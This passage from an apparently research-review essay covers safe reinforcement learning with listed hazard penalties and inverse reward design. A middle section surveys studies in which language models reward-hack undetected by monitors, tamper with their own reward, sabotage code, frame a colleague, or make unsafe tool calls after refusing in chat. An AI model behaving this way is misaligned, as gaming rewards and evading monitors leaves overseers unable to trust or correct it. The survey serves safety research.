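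One of Housman's proposals would have let players abandon damaged ships, which would then no longer count. If the organizers adopted that rule, the self-sinking ship is harder to explain, because there would have been little need for a damaged ship to sink itself.

The second win is much harder to check. A Traveller player who posts as petedavies searched for the composition of the 1982 fleet and couldn't find it, and *Note to Self* reports the same failure. George Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, writes that the final 1982 rules came out only about a week before the tournament and that the organizers asked Lenat not to return, but he got both details from Lenat. In 2023, after Lenat's death, White_Flame announced in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that the program and some Traveller files had been found in a Stanford archive. Someone has since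 got Eurisko running again, so it may be possible to rerun the fleet design.

The first win and some attempt to change the rules therefore seem well supported. The most important claim here, that new loopholes outnumbered the closed ones, relies on Lenat's own account. The evidence for a more recent case is also second-hand. Simanaitis (2026) relays a report that an AI model found new exploits faster than researchers could patch them, through more than 100 iterations of five scenarios.

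### A blocked strategy and an unlisted harm

Like a patch, an enumerated cost does not lower the score of events outside its scope. Changing the multiplier therefore does not change the ranking of options with no listed cost, as with the vase and garden routes in the three-route house.

Unlisted harm needn't resemble the behavior that the penalty blocks. Smashing vases is nothing like standing on a marked patch of floor, and the robot smashed them only because their shelf stood on the next-best route. A designer guided by Yudkowsky's argument would look for a robot that skirts the edge of the zone or enters it in some way the sensors miss. That search would find some real problems, but not the vases. It would find the faster cut-in, which straightens out before the car behind arrives and so escapes blame under the BehaviorBench rules. It would also find a robot pushing a block through a hazard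 that the robot itself must avoid. Both are nearest unblocked strategies in the strict sense.

A threshold above zero also differs from a ban because it permits some of the listed harm. Yudkowsky's AI stops using heroin as a strategy once the penalty is in place, so only the replacement does harm. Under a threshold above zero, the robot in the three-route house still crosses the zone on some trips and passes the vases on the others, so both the listed and the unlisted harm occur.

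Unlisted harm also doesn't depend on designers being unable to list neighboring strategies. The designers of Safety Gym could add its unpenalized vase to the list of hazards by turning on one switch, and the set of available strategies there doesn't grow between rounds of training.

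## Whether penalizing listed hazards makes agents cautious in general

Armstrong hoped that a robot could infer from a few rules about vases that it should also avoid harming the cat and the paintings. A Lagrangian method doesn't require that inference, but neural networks often apply what they learn to cases outside their training, so a network penalized for a few hazards might become careful about others too. None of the studies below runs the full experiment needed to settle this, though a few come close to running one part of it.

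### The experiment that would settle it

An experiment to test this would mainly compare robots trained with and without the hazard constraint, as already suggested for Safety Gym's free vase. It would also include training runs at several thresholds, all from the same starting point.

In the three-route house, tightening the threshold from 4 to 0 steadily raises vase damage from 0 to 3 if the shelf is on route B, and lowers it from 3 to 0 if the shelf is inside the zone. A steady trend across thresholds is less likely to be due to chance than a single difference between two agents.

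The thresholds must be lower than the unconstrained agent's cost, or the constraint changes nothing. In the easiest versions of two of Tomilin and colleagues' tasks, the unconstrained robot already stayed under the limit of 25. Each setting also needs several training runs. In their experiments, the 95% confidence interval extended about 40% to either side of the average score with three runs, and about 22% with five. If vase contacts vary as much, five runs per setting would be too few to detect the 11% rise estimated earlier for a robot that roams at random.

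If unlisted harm changes, the researcher still has to find out why, and there are three likely routes.

The agent may change its path. This produces displacement or incidental protection, depending on what stands along the new path.

An agent penalized for listed hazards may slow down or do less. If it does less, damage falls per episode but not per completed task. If it drives more slowly, each contact can be gentler. One of Tomilin and colleagues' tasks limits speed, at the hardest level to half of what an unconstrained robot reaches. At half the speed, a robot has a quarter of the kinetic energy. Penalizing speed could therefore protect vases in any room, even though the robot has learned nothing about vases.

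Alternatively, the agent may have learned a concept of harm broader than its examples. This is general caution, and it should persist under changes that would make the other two routes fail.

| What the agent does differently | Unlisted harm per episode | Unlisted harm per completed task | After the objects move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes another path | Up or down | Up or down | Can reverse |
| Does less of the task | Down | About the same | Much as before |
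| Drives more slowly | Down, if speed does the damage | Down, if speed does the damage | Still down |
| Applies a wider concept of harm | Down | Down | Still down |

To find out whether the robot has only learned to drive slowly or has learned a wider concept, the researcher could add a harm that doesn't depend on speed, such as tracking mud across a rug, and see whether the robot goes around the rug.

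### What robot studies measure instead

Researchers in the field rarely count anything that the cost function leaves out. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) list the measures that existing benchmarks use: average reward per episode, average cost per episode, cost per step over the whole of training, and an average over the costliest outcomes. They consider this list inadequate and add a measure of how many unsafe steps an agent takes in a row. In their example, two paths have similar total costs, but the longest unsafe stretch is 8 steps in one and 3 in the other. This distinction is useful, but the new measure, like the existing cost measures, is computed from the listed cost.

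Tomilin and colleagues' experiments have most of the required design. They trained robots with and without a constraint, and ran PPO-Lagrangian at thresholds of 15, 25 and 35. Tightening the limit by 10 reduced reward much more than loosening it by 10 increased it. They recorded only reward and listed cost, so their results are only indirect evidence about the three routes.

In some of the results, the constraint changed the robot's path. In a task that rewards a robot for circling a point, the unconstrained robot orbited outside the permitted boundary for the entire episode. A constrained robot made a tighter loop inside the boundary and briefly touched one hazard. The constrained robot would have posed less danger to an unlisted object just outside the boundary but more danger to one on the tighter loop.

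In other results, unlisted harm may well have fallen simply because the robots accomplished less. PPO-Lagrangian met the cost limit in 96% of the 24 combinations of task and level, more than any other method, but earned the highest reward among the safe methods in only two of them.

### A safety critic that moved to new tasks

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, tested whether learned safety carries over to a new task. They trained a network, called a safety critic, to estimate how likely an action is to end in failure. A designer supplies only a label $I(s)$, which equals 1 if the robot has fallen over or dropped its object and 0 otherwise. The critic learns

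$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s_t,a_t)=I(s_t)+(1-I(s_t))\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t'>t}\gamma^{\,t'-t}\,I(s_{t'})\Big],$$

where the discount $\gamma$ gives less weight to failures further ahead. With $\gamma=0.7$, a certain fall three steps away scores 0.34 and one six steps away scores 0.12. If the limit is 0.2, the robot may not take the first action but may take the second. Failure ends the episode, so the sum never counts more than one.

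In the first phase of training, the robot practices an easier task where failures do little harm, and the critic learns from the robot's mistakes. In the second, the robot learns a harder task while the critic screens out actions above the limit, and a Lagrange multiplier discourages the policy from proposing them.

Srinivasan and colleagues tried this in three simulations and compared it with SAC, the same learning algorithm without a critic.

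- An agent had to reach a goal across a narrow bridge between two lava pits, with random noise in its movements. With the critic, it fell in about 1% of the time during learning.
- A four-legged robot practiced running at 0.3 m/s and then learned to run at 0.4 m/s. It fell about 5% of the time, and the version without a critic fell about three times as often.
- A robotic hand practiced turning a cube and then had to turn it further. With the critic, it dropped the cube less often than with any other method, but SAC did the task better.

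These results support Ray and colleagues' conjecture that constraints carry over to new tasks, at least closely related ones. They don't test general caution, because the failure label is the same in both phases. The robot that learned not to fall at 0.3 m/s also avoided falling at 0.4 m/s, but there was nothing else in its way that it could damage.

They do include examples of the other two routes. On the bridge, the agent went straight between the pits when the limit on the chance of failure was 0.2, but took the long way around when it was 0.05. If something fragile stood along the detour, the stricter limit would endanger it. When every available action is too risky, the robot takes the least risky one, typically a steadying movement that earns little reward for the rest of the episode.

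It's unclear whether the critic would rate an action near an unfamiliar object as safe or unsafe, and neither rating would be reliable. Srinivasan and colleagues' safety proof assumes that practice covers the states and actions the robot will encounter later, and they leave other cases to future work. They also tried to keep the critic from being too cautious. A critic trained on data from the clumsy early policy can rate even a careful action as unsafe, because reckless actions tended to follow it. So they trained the critic on data from policies that it already constrained.

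The merging experiments with altruistic cars are no closer to the full test, because none of those cars had a constraint on its own collisions.

### Penalizing only the hacks that a monitor catches

The closest work to the full experiment is on reward hacking in language models. Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. For instance, a model asked to write a program might find out what the tests expect and print those answers.

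*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes six toy environments, each with a legitimate task, a hack that earns extra reward, and a monitor that catches only some instances of the hack. The hacks it catches are penalized. A missed hack is undetected rather than unlisted, but it carries no penalty, so the learning algorithm treats it exactly like an unlisted harm. The researchers trained with and without the penalty and measured both kinds of hack. The penalty did not suppress the hacks that the monitor missed.

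The researchers adjusted the environments until unpenalized training led to frequent detectable hacking and penalties failed to suppress the undetectable kind. The result is therefore weaker evidence against general caution than it would be if it had come as a surprise. It shows that a penalty can leave unlisted behavior intact, but not how often this happens. It also isn't necessarily displacement, which would require undetected hacking to rise above its level without the penalty.

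Gradient routing, the researchers' own remedy, also depends on what the monitor catches. It directs what the model learns from flagged examples into a part of the network that the researchers can later remove. In one addition environment, the model still hacked about 60% of the time after they swapped the detectable and undetectable cases.

Penalties do work on behavior they cover. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a flat penalty for each detected hack let the small model Qwen2.5-7B recover its genuine success rate and keep improving, whereas stricter prompting reduced that rate to zero. The method relies on knowing when the model hacks, so the experiment has no uncaught hacks to measure.

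*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) adds penalties during training as new tricks appear in a model's counseling answers or creative writing, so it can't penalize a trick before the model uses it. The list could stop growing if penalizing the early tricks made the model stop gaming the reward in general, but the paper doesn't test that. The researchers also retrained the reward model on the tricks they had found, but its accuracy rose only from 78.48% to 78.61%, and hacking continued.

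### How bad behavior spreads

There is much more research on a related effect, in which training on one bad behavior produces others. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then gave harmful and hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect didn't appear in Betley and colleagues' control models, which were trained on secure code or on insecure code presented as educational.

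Later work confirms the effect but finds it less regular than it first seemed. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original rate of misaligned answers, about 20%, came from eight questions chosen after the fact for interesting behavior. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. They trained GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure and on secure code and compared the two versions of each model on 240 prompts. GPT-4o reproduced the effect. Only 2 of the open models showed it in both training runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. The misbehavior appeared late in training, after the models had mostly learned the coding task, so stopping early often avoided it.

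The training topic matters too. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

Reward hacking can have the same effect. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, taught a model about hacks and trained it in real coding environments that it could exploit. It learned to hack, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage code. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated this at the UK AI Security Institute with open models. Their models hacked consistently, but the wider misbehavior was inconsistent. Among the runs that taught the hacks through synthetic documents,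 the worst averaged 12.8% over six tests of misbehavior, mostly because the model framed a colleague 65% of the time in one test. In a setting that also described the hacks in the prompt, the largest model misbehaved less than the same model trained with the hacks disabled.

MacDiarmid and colleagues found that one remedy, which stopped the model from reward hacking, also prevented sabotage. A narrow restriction can therefore reduce harms it doesn't target. This is close to incidental protection, because learning to hack would have led to the sabotage. It doesn't show that the restriction made the model more careful than one that never had the chance to hack.

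Reward hacking also spreads from one exploit to another, though unevenly. For EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers trained models on some of 26 kinds of exploit and tested them on others. GPT-OSS models hacked more on the new exploits whether or not the prompt asked them to, while Qwen models did so only when asked.

### Why this doesn't show that caution spreads

It is partly reasonable to infer from these findings that models have a general concept of harm, and that penalizing a few harms would therefore reduce all of them. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) relays an argument that models learn the broad form of misbehavior because the training algorithm can reach it more easily than the narrow form. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) argues that many types of harmful answer share one mechanism inside the network. The paper removes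 parts of a network using examples of one type of harm, then tests the network on another. If this mechanism exists, a penalty on one harm might weaken it.

But a penalty may not act on the shared mechanism. A model can reduce a drug penalty to zero by refusing every request about drugs, without changing its other answers. The models in these experiments also started out safe, so training had much more room to make them worse than to improve them. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that were better aligned at the start deteriorated more, although they caution that this may reflect how sensitive such models are to any further training.

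In the same study, training on secure code slightly degraded the models' alignment. If good behavior spread the way bad behavior does, this training should have made them more trustworthy in general. The result is only a hint, because learning to write good code differs from being penalized for bad code, and because the models had little room to improve.

The researchers who trained Llama on financial data then steered its internal activations toward honesty. Its honesty score rose well above the original model's, and its misaligned answers fell from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%. This suggests that strengthening one good trait can partly improve others, but the researchers adjusted the network directly rather than training it with a penalty.

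*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), as described in *Knowingly Wrong*, found that common fixes for misalignment, such as further training on harmless data, hid it from general tests, but it remained on prompts that resembled the original training. Similarly, a model might look careful on tests that resemble its safety training and careless elsewhere.

### Refusals that carry over to other harms

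Some experiments measure whether caution spreads by training a model to refuse one type of harmful request and testing it on another, as with the rare harm categories discussed earlier.

*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) studies models that locate things in images when asked. After safety training that covered only directly harmful requests, the model refused 73.4% of requests in a test of bias. After training that covered only bias, it refused 78.5% of directly harmful requests, but only 25.6% of another set of harmful requests absent from the training. Refusal training with questions about images hardly changed how often the model refused to locate things for harmful purposes. Training it to refuse those location requests raised refusals for both image questions and location requests, but also made the model refuse more harmless questions.

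*SafeSwitch* (2025) reports a similar result for text. It trained a refusal component on one of two safety benchmarks and tested it on requests outside its training data. With either benchmark, the component made the model safer than the original. The benchmark with more varied harms carried over better, and training on both worked best. Variety seems to matter, which is a reason to write a longer list even if it will never be complete.

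Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, ran an experiment closer to a penalty. They trained models on a series of tasks that the models could game, starting with flattery, and some went on to tamper with their own reward. Retraining the models not to game the early tasks reduced the tampering but didn't eliminate it. Training against a milder harm therefore reduced an unlisted one. However, earlier training had taught these models to game, so the result may show only that removing a bad habit removes some of its effects, not that a penalty creates caution.

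Caution can also fail when training rewards harm. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes a model that received training meant to give it good character, followed by reinforcement learning that rewarded hacks. The character training didn't prevent the hacking, which the researchers measured on coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating. A general disposition may therefore need its own protection during later training.

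### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Caution is least likely to carry over when a model moves from answering questions to taking actions. After MacDiarmid and colleagues gave their misaligned model ordinary safety training with chat prompts, it behaved well in chat tests but still misbehaved on agentic tasks. More varied safety training helped.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured how often five open models made unsafe tool calls for harmful requests they had refused in chat. They wrote matched versions of each request, one for plain chat and others for a model with tools that could change a student's grade, send a wire transfer or retrieve a patient's record. A program checked each tool call against 20 forbidden actions, such as placing an order with the approval field filled in to skip approval. Qwen3-14B, for example, refused about 289 of 384 harmful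 requests in chat but made an unsafe call on about 150 of those 289 when it had tools.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Of those, unsafe call with tools | With a neutral system prompt | With a safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% |
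| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% |

Command R has the lowest rate of unsafe calls per request because it uses tools less, so the low rate doesn't show that it chooses its actions more carefully. It called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used tools less than most models on harmless requests. A benchmark that reported only unsafe calls per request would have ranked it as the safest model.

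Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern inside the networks, where a signal associated with refusal was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available. Restoring the signal to its level in chat stopped 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly because the model then made no call at all. Turning it up further stopped nearly all unsafe calls, but only at strengths that also blocked harmless calls or garbled the output.

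The tool versions of the requests named specific tools and the chat versions didn't, so some of the gap may come from the wording. The models are also fairly small, but *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found a similar gap in six frontier models, with 219 cases remaining even under prompts that stressed safety. Both studies show that caution in chat didn't fully carry over to actions. They can't show how much of it did, because neither compares the same model with and without safety training.

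*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) goes further and argues that training agents to refuse is a mistake in principle. Whether an agent's action is harmful often depends on what the user authorized, which the text may not reveal. The paper reports that refusal training makes agents fail at long tasks even when there is no threat, while leaving them open to attack. If that holds generally, such training would reduce unlisted harm mainly by making agents less useful.

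### Which conditions favor which outcome

Displacement is most likely when the agent is capable, the threshold is tight enough to change its behavior, and the best remaining way to earn reward endangers something not on the list. There is good evidence for the mechanism, since robots do reroute around listed hazards, but no study described here counts what they damage on the new route. Incidental protection should be common where the same act causes both listed and unlisted harms, or where the list restricts something as general as speed. MacDiarmid and colleagues' result is the best example, although other open models have only partly matched the model that produced it.

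Agents doing less is the easiest outcome to find. It happens with tight limits, hard tasks and crude controls, and it explains some of the apparent safety of both constrained robots and language models. It also disappears if designers improve the agent's performance without changing its list of hazards, so a safety result that depends on the agent doing less may not last.

Penalizing listed hazards seems to make an agent cautious in general only if its network already represents many harms as related. A language model can learn this from its training text, but a small robot controller that learns from scratch probably can't. The training examples also need to be varied, and the new harm has to appear in a familiar format. Under those conditions, there is moderate evidence that caution partly transfers to unlisted harms. For robots and cars trained with penalties for listed hazards, there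 is almost no evidence for or against transfer.

Tomilin and colleagues estimate that their full set of hundreds of benchmark runs takes two weeks on a single graphics processor. The missing experiment, adding an unlisted object to one of their arenas and counting how often the robots hit it, would take a small fraction of that time.

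## Lavaland and the designer who forgot lava

An agent trained with a list of hazards normally treats the list as covering everything its designer wants to avoid. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that the agent should instead treat what the designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wanted. This gives a way to calculate something like what Armstrong hoped a robot could learn, the purpose of its owner's rules about vases.

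"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer named Alice who builds a robot that has to reach a target across lawns and dirt paths. She writes a reward that favors short routes and discourages driving on grass. She doesn't think of lava, so the reward has no term for it, and when the robot later meets lava it drives into it. Inverse reward design also takes into account the maps on which Alice tested her reward, none of which had lava. A reward that penalized lava would have produced the same behavior on those maps, so the robot can't conclude that she doesn't mind lava.

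People interpret each other this way. "Some of the apples are red" usually means that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. But that inference fails if the speaker has seen only half the apples.

### From one reward to many possible rewards

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a path $\xi$ by a vector of features $\phi(\xi)$, such as how much of each terrain it crosses. The reward for the path is $w^\top\phi(\xi)$, where $w$ holds one weight per feature. They use negative weights for bad terrain instead of a separate cost function, so a forgotten hazard is a feature with a weight of zero.

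Their central assumption is that a designer is likely to write a given reward to the extent that it leads to truly good behavior in the training environment. As a formula,

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big)}{\tilde Z(w^*)}.$$

Bayes' rule turns this around and gives the probability that some candidate $w$ is the true reward:

$$P(w^*=w\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\;\propto\;\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,w^\top\tilde\phi\big)}{\tilde Z(w)}\;P(w).$$

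- $\tilde w$ is the proxy reward, the weights Alice wrote down.
- $w^*$ is the true reward, the weights she wanted.
- $\tilde M$ is the training environment, meaning the map she had in mind when she wrote the proxy.
- $\tilde\phi$ is the average feature vector of the paths the robot would take on that map if it maximized $\tilde w$. So $w^\top\tilde\phi$ measures how good those paths would be if $w$ were the true reward.
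- $\beta$ measures Alice's skill. At zero she picks a proxy at random, and at high values she almost always picks the best one.
- $\tilde Z(w)$ adds up the same exponential over every proxy she could have written.
- $P(w)$ is the prior, the robot's belief before it sees the proxy.

Without $\tilde Z(w)$, the robot would favor any candidate that gave a high reward to every path, whatever Alice had written. This term also takes the most computation, because the robot must work out how it would behave under each proxy in the sum. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two shortcuts. In one, the robot uses a random sample of proxies. In the other, it finds the path that Alice's proxy produces on the training map, treats that path as if she had demonstrated it $\beta$ times, and infers her goal from the demonstrations.

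### Lava worth 0 or −4

Suppose the robot considers only two hypotheses, each with a prior probability of one half. Either lava is harmless and has a weight of 0, or crossing it carries a penalty of 4.

Alice's map has no lava, so the lava entry of $\tilde\phi$ is zero whatever proxy she writes. The lava weight then drops out of both $w^\top\tilde\phi$ and $\tilde Z(w)$, her proxy is equally likely under the two hypotheses, and the odds stay even. However skilled a designer is, her proxy gives no information about terrain that isn't on her map.

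Now the robot reaches a new map, where it can drive straight across some lava or take a detour.

| Path | Reward if lava is harmless | Reward if lava costs 4 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 10 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Detour | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

A robot that takes the proxy literally compares 10 with 7 and goes through the lava. So does a robot that averages over the hypotheses, since averaging gives lava a single weight of −2. The averaging robot would take the detour only if the probability that lava is harmful rose above three-quarters. A robot that plans for the worst case compares 6 with 7 and takes the detour. To be protected, the robot needs both uncertainty about lava and a planning rule that uses it to avoid harm.

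The worst-case rule's choice depends on which path the robot uses as a baseline. Suppose the robot scores each path by how much better it is than the straight path under the same hypothesis. The straight path scores 0 under both hypotheses and the detour scores −3 or +1, so the rule picks the straight path through the lava. If the robot measures against the detour instead, the straight path scores +3 or −1 and the detour scores 0, so it takes the detour again.

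Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed this and compared several reference points. The average features of the robot's paths on the training map worked best. They suspect this was because the test maps resembled the training maps, so a familiar kind of path was usually available. With the starting position as the reference point, a robot that is very unsure about its surroundings tends to stay put.

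They also found that the robot should look for the worst case at each step, not once for the whole path. The robot works with a sample of candidate rewards. Checking each step protects it if one candidate penalizes lava and another penalizes a different bad terrain, whereas checking the whole path requires a single candidate that penalizes both.

### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a gridworld called Lavaland, where a robot moves between cells of grass, dirt, lava and target. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map was 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They measured the share of test runs in which the robot touched lava, and compared a robot that took the proxy literally with robots that used inverse reward design and worst-case planning.

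In the simplest version, the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, including lava. In another version, it had two sensors whose readings always matched in training. On the test map, lava looked like the target to the first sensor and like grass to the second, so a proxy reward that happened to rely on the first sensor led the robot into the lava. Inverse reward design reduced the share of runs that touched lava in both versions. With two sensors, the robot preferred a target on which the readings matched, because a reward based on either sensor would have worked equally well in training.

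These versions give the robot a lava indicator, which a designer who forgot lava would be unlikely to build. So in the harder versions, the robot received 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain, and none of them stood for lava. The intended proxy was +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and the designer could express it in two ways.

One proxy was a linear formula fitted to 1,000 sample readings of the three familiar terrains. Its results essentially matched those of the simple versions, although nobody had told the robot that lava existed. Many weightings of 50 numbers give the same rewards for dirt, grass and target but different rewards for lava. Some give lava a low reward, which is enough for a worst-case planner to avoid it.

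The other way was to train a classifier that labeled each cell as dirt, grass or target, and attach the rewards to the labels. All the robots did much worse with this proxy. The classifier had no label for lava, so it would label some lava cells as target. If each of a map's ten lava cells had a 5% chance of being labeled target, the map would have a 40% chance of containing at least one false target. Inverse reward design was also harder with this proxy, because the robot had to find a linear formula that explained behavior based on the labels and also estimate how uncertain to be about that formula.

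The classifier version is the closest of the four to an enumerated cost, because both sort the world into named categories before assigning any numbers. A robot that receives only the categories may therefore benefit less from the method than one that receives the raw readings.

### What worst-case planning gives up

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, as well as bad ones. Suppose the unfamiliar terrain is equally likely to add 20 to the reward or subtract 4. The straight path is then worth 30 or 6, for an average of 18, but the worst-case planner still takes the detour, worth 7, because the straight path could be worth only 6. The robot is cautious about anything new, whether or not it is harmful. The researchers expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be the key to fixing this.

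The true reward must also be among the candidates. If the robot saw terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no linear formula would describe what Alice wants, and the robot's beliefs would settle on something wrong. The method also assumes that Alice's mistakes are random slips around a good choice, whereas real designers may make the same mistake repeatedly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left human studies for later, so the omission of lava in Lavaland was not a real designer's mistake.

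The method also requires knowing which environment the designer had in mind, which may be hard to find out. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (2025) addresses a related problem, where a user and an agent have different expectations of the task or its environment.

### Asking about flights that Alice never took

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) added the questions. It starts with a hazard that the designer could see all along. Alice is training an assistant to buy plane tickets. She likes low prices, but would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. At first she penalizes only price, and the assistant picks a $6 flight with a layover. She adds a penalty for layovers, and it picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted, so she stops there. She hasn't penalized overnight flights because the assistant hasn't wrongly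 picked one, but it does so on the next set of flights.

Inverse reward design can't fix this by itself, because the finished reward shows only that the $7 flight was best. The assistant can fix it by asking Alice about flights she wouldn't choose. It offers her two rewards that both ignore layovers, one leading to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. She picks the second, and the assistant learns that avoiding the overnight leg matters more to her than saving $2.

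A designer can convey far more by comparing suboptimal rewards with each other than by only picking the best one. If she is perfectly accurate, picking the best of 10 candidate rewards has at most 10 possible outcomes, while comparing them in pairs until all are ranked has $10!$, or about 3.6 million.

Mindermann and colleagues tested this with simulated designers, on flights described by 20 features and in a gridworld with 20 objects. After as few as five answers, an agent that asked small questions lost less true reward on new problems than one that used full inverse reward design. Choosing the most informative question also worked better than choosing at random. In one test, the true reward included interactions between features, but the agent assumed that it was linear. The agent became very confident and still performed badly, so low uncertainty doesn't prove that the right reward was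 among the candidates.

Their method doesn't help with lava. They state that they can't infer the weight of a feature absent from the training environment, since no question about behavior there would involve it. They suggest designing new environments in which such features appear.

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, applied that idea to driving. Their program searches a large set of possible traffic scenes for the one from which it would learn the most about the true reward. The current reward tends to fail in these scenes. The designer revises the reward for that scene, and the cycle repeats. In a simplified task where a car had to merge into the leftmost lane, the method improved the car's behavior in new scenes faster than the alternatives they compared it with.

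He and Dragan note that this works best if the set of scenes covers everything the car will meet after deployment. That is difficult to achieve. In their own simulator, for example, the other cars drive at constant speed, so a car that is cut off never swerves into a third car, and no proposed scene could remind the designer of that crash.

Liampas (2023), in *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, moves the questions to the environments where the robot works. The robot collects a batch of new environments, asks the designer to compare rewards in each one, and carries its updated beliefs over to the next batch. Meanwhile, it plans cautiously, either for the worst case or by subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average reward. In the two-hypothesis example, the straight path has an average reward of 8 and a variance of 4, so the variance penalty makes the robot pick the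 detour if the multiple is above 0.25.

Liampas reports that the method adapts quickly to features that first appear in a later batch. This deals with lava directly, provided that the robot recognizes lava as something new. That is easy in the 12-by-12 gridworlds the evidence comes from, because every cell is already a vector of features.

### Robots that name what they are unsure of

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) applies similar reasoning to robots that learn from demonstrations instead of a written reward. In one example, a person shows a robot arm how to carry a coffee cup, keeping the cup upright every time but passing a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the laptop doesn't matter or the person was too busy with the cup to think about it. In the paper's model of the demonstrations, a feature the person didn't attend to drops out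 of the likelihood, just as lava does when a map has none.

Their robot looks for features that vary more across demonstrations than they would if the person were controlling them. It then says which feature it is unsure about and asks for demonstrations that take that feature into account. In simulation, this recovered the true reward faster than asking about randomly chosen features.

The user study gives more mixed support. Twelve people each taught a real robot under three conditions. When the robot named the feature, the learned reward improved by 0.021 on a normalized scale. It got worse by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance, and by 0.016 when the robot first showed people what it had learned. Part of the gain came from the analysis, which gave the named feature extra weight in the new demonstrations. When Merker and colleagues applied that weighting to all three conditions, the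 differences were no longer significant.

A sequel, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, October 2026), replaces the extra demonstrations with comparisons. The robot shows two possible movements and the person picks one. The robot begins the questions by keeping what it learned about features the person demonstrated well, dropping its beliefs about features they neglected, and assuming that irrelevant features have weights near zero. Averaged over 20 simulated settings, this approach beat the standard method by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. In a study with 12 participants, the new starting beliefs and a sentence telling people which feature to watch each improved the result.

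Both versions start with a set of candidate features, and a language model decides which of them matter for the task, so neither version finds a feature outside that set. In the earlier study, the language model is prompted to label a feature unnecessary if it is unclear whether it would affect behavior. A hazard that the model is unsure about therefore never reaches the person, which is the opposite of how the Lavaland robot handles doubt.

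The sequel is a little softer, since it only pulls such weights toward zero. But when the robot tells the person to watch one feature, it also assumes that the answer depends on that feature alone, so the answer can't correct the language model's mistake if it dismissed a real hazard. The simulated experiments wouldn't reveal such a mistake, because the extra objects on the table, such as an apple and a fork, didn't matter to the simulated person.

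### Absent from the map, or present and left out

The robot can apply the same inference to a list of hazards by treating the list as the proxy. It estimates how likely the designer would have been to write that list if some unlisted event were harmful. If the hazard was absent when the designer wrote the list, its omission is no evidence either way.

If the hazard was there, the omission does count as evidence. Put the lava on Alice's own map, across the straight path, with the same rewards as before. Suppose she can write only two proxies, one without a lava penalty, which sends the robot straight, and one with a penalty of 4, which sends it around. The omission then favors the harmless hypothesis by a factor of

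$$\frac{e^{10\beta}/(e^{10\beta}+e^{7\beta})}{e^{6\beta}/(e^{6\beta}+e^{7\beta})}.$$

With $\beta=1$, Alice would leave out the penalty 95% of the time if lava were harmless and 27% of the time if it weren't. Its absence therefore raises the odds that lava is harmless from even to about 3.5 to 1. With $\beta=5$, the odds rise to about 149 to 1.

A robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour if even one candidate in its sample penalizes lava, whatever these odds. But at 149 to 1, a sample of 50 candidates would include one only about 28% of the time. So if a designer overlooked lava on her own map, the robot would usually drive through it, and this becomes more likely as the robot's estimate of her competence rises.

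The test is whether leaving the hazard off the list changed what the agent did in front of the designer. The overnight flight shows that presence alone isn't enough.

| Left off the list | Present when the designer wrote the list? | Did the omission change the agent's behavior? | Evidence that the designer doesn't mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava in Lavaland | No | No | None |
| Overnight flights | Yes | No | None |
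| Lava across the path on Alice's map | Yes | Yes | Strong, if she is skilled |
| Safety Gym's free vase | Yes | Probably, since a robot can shove it aside | Some |
| Safety Gym's free pillar | Yes | Little, since a pillar blocks the way | Little |
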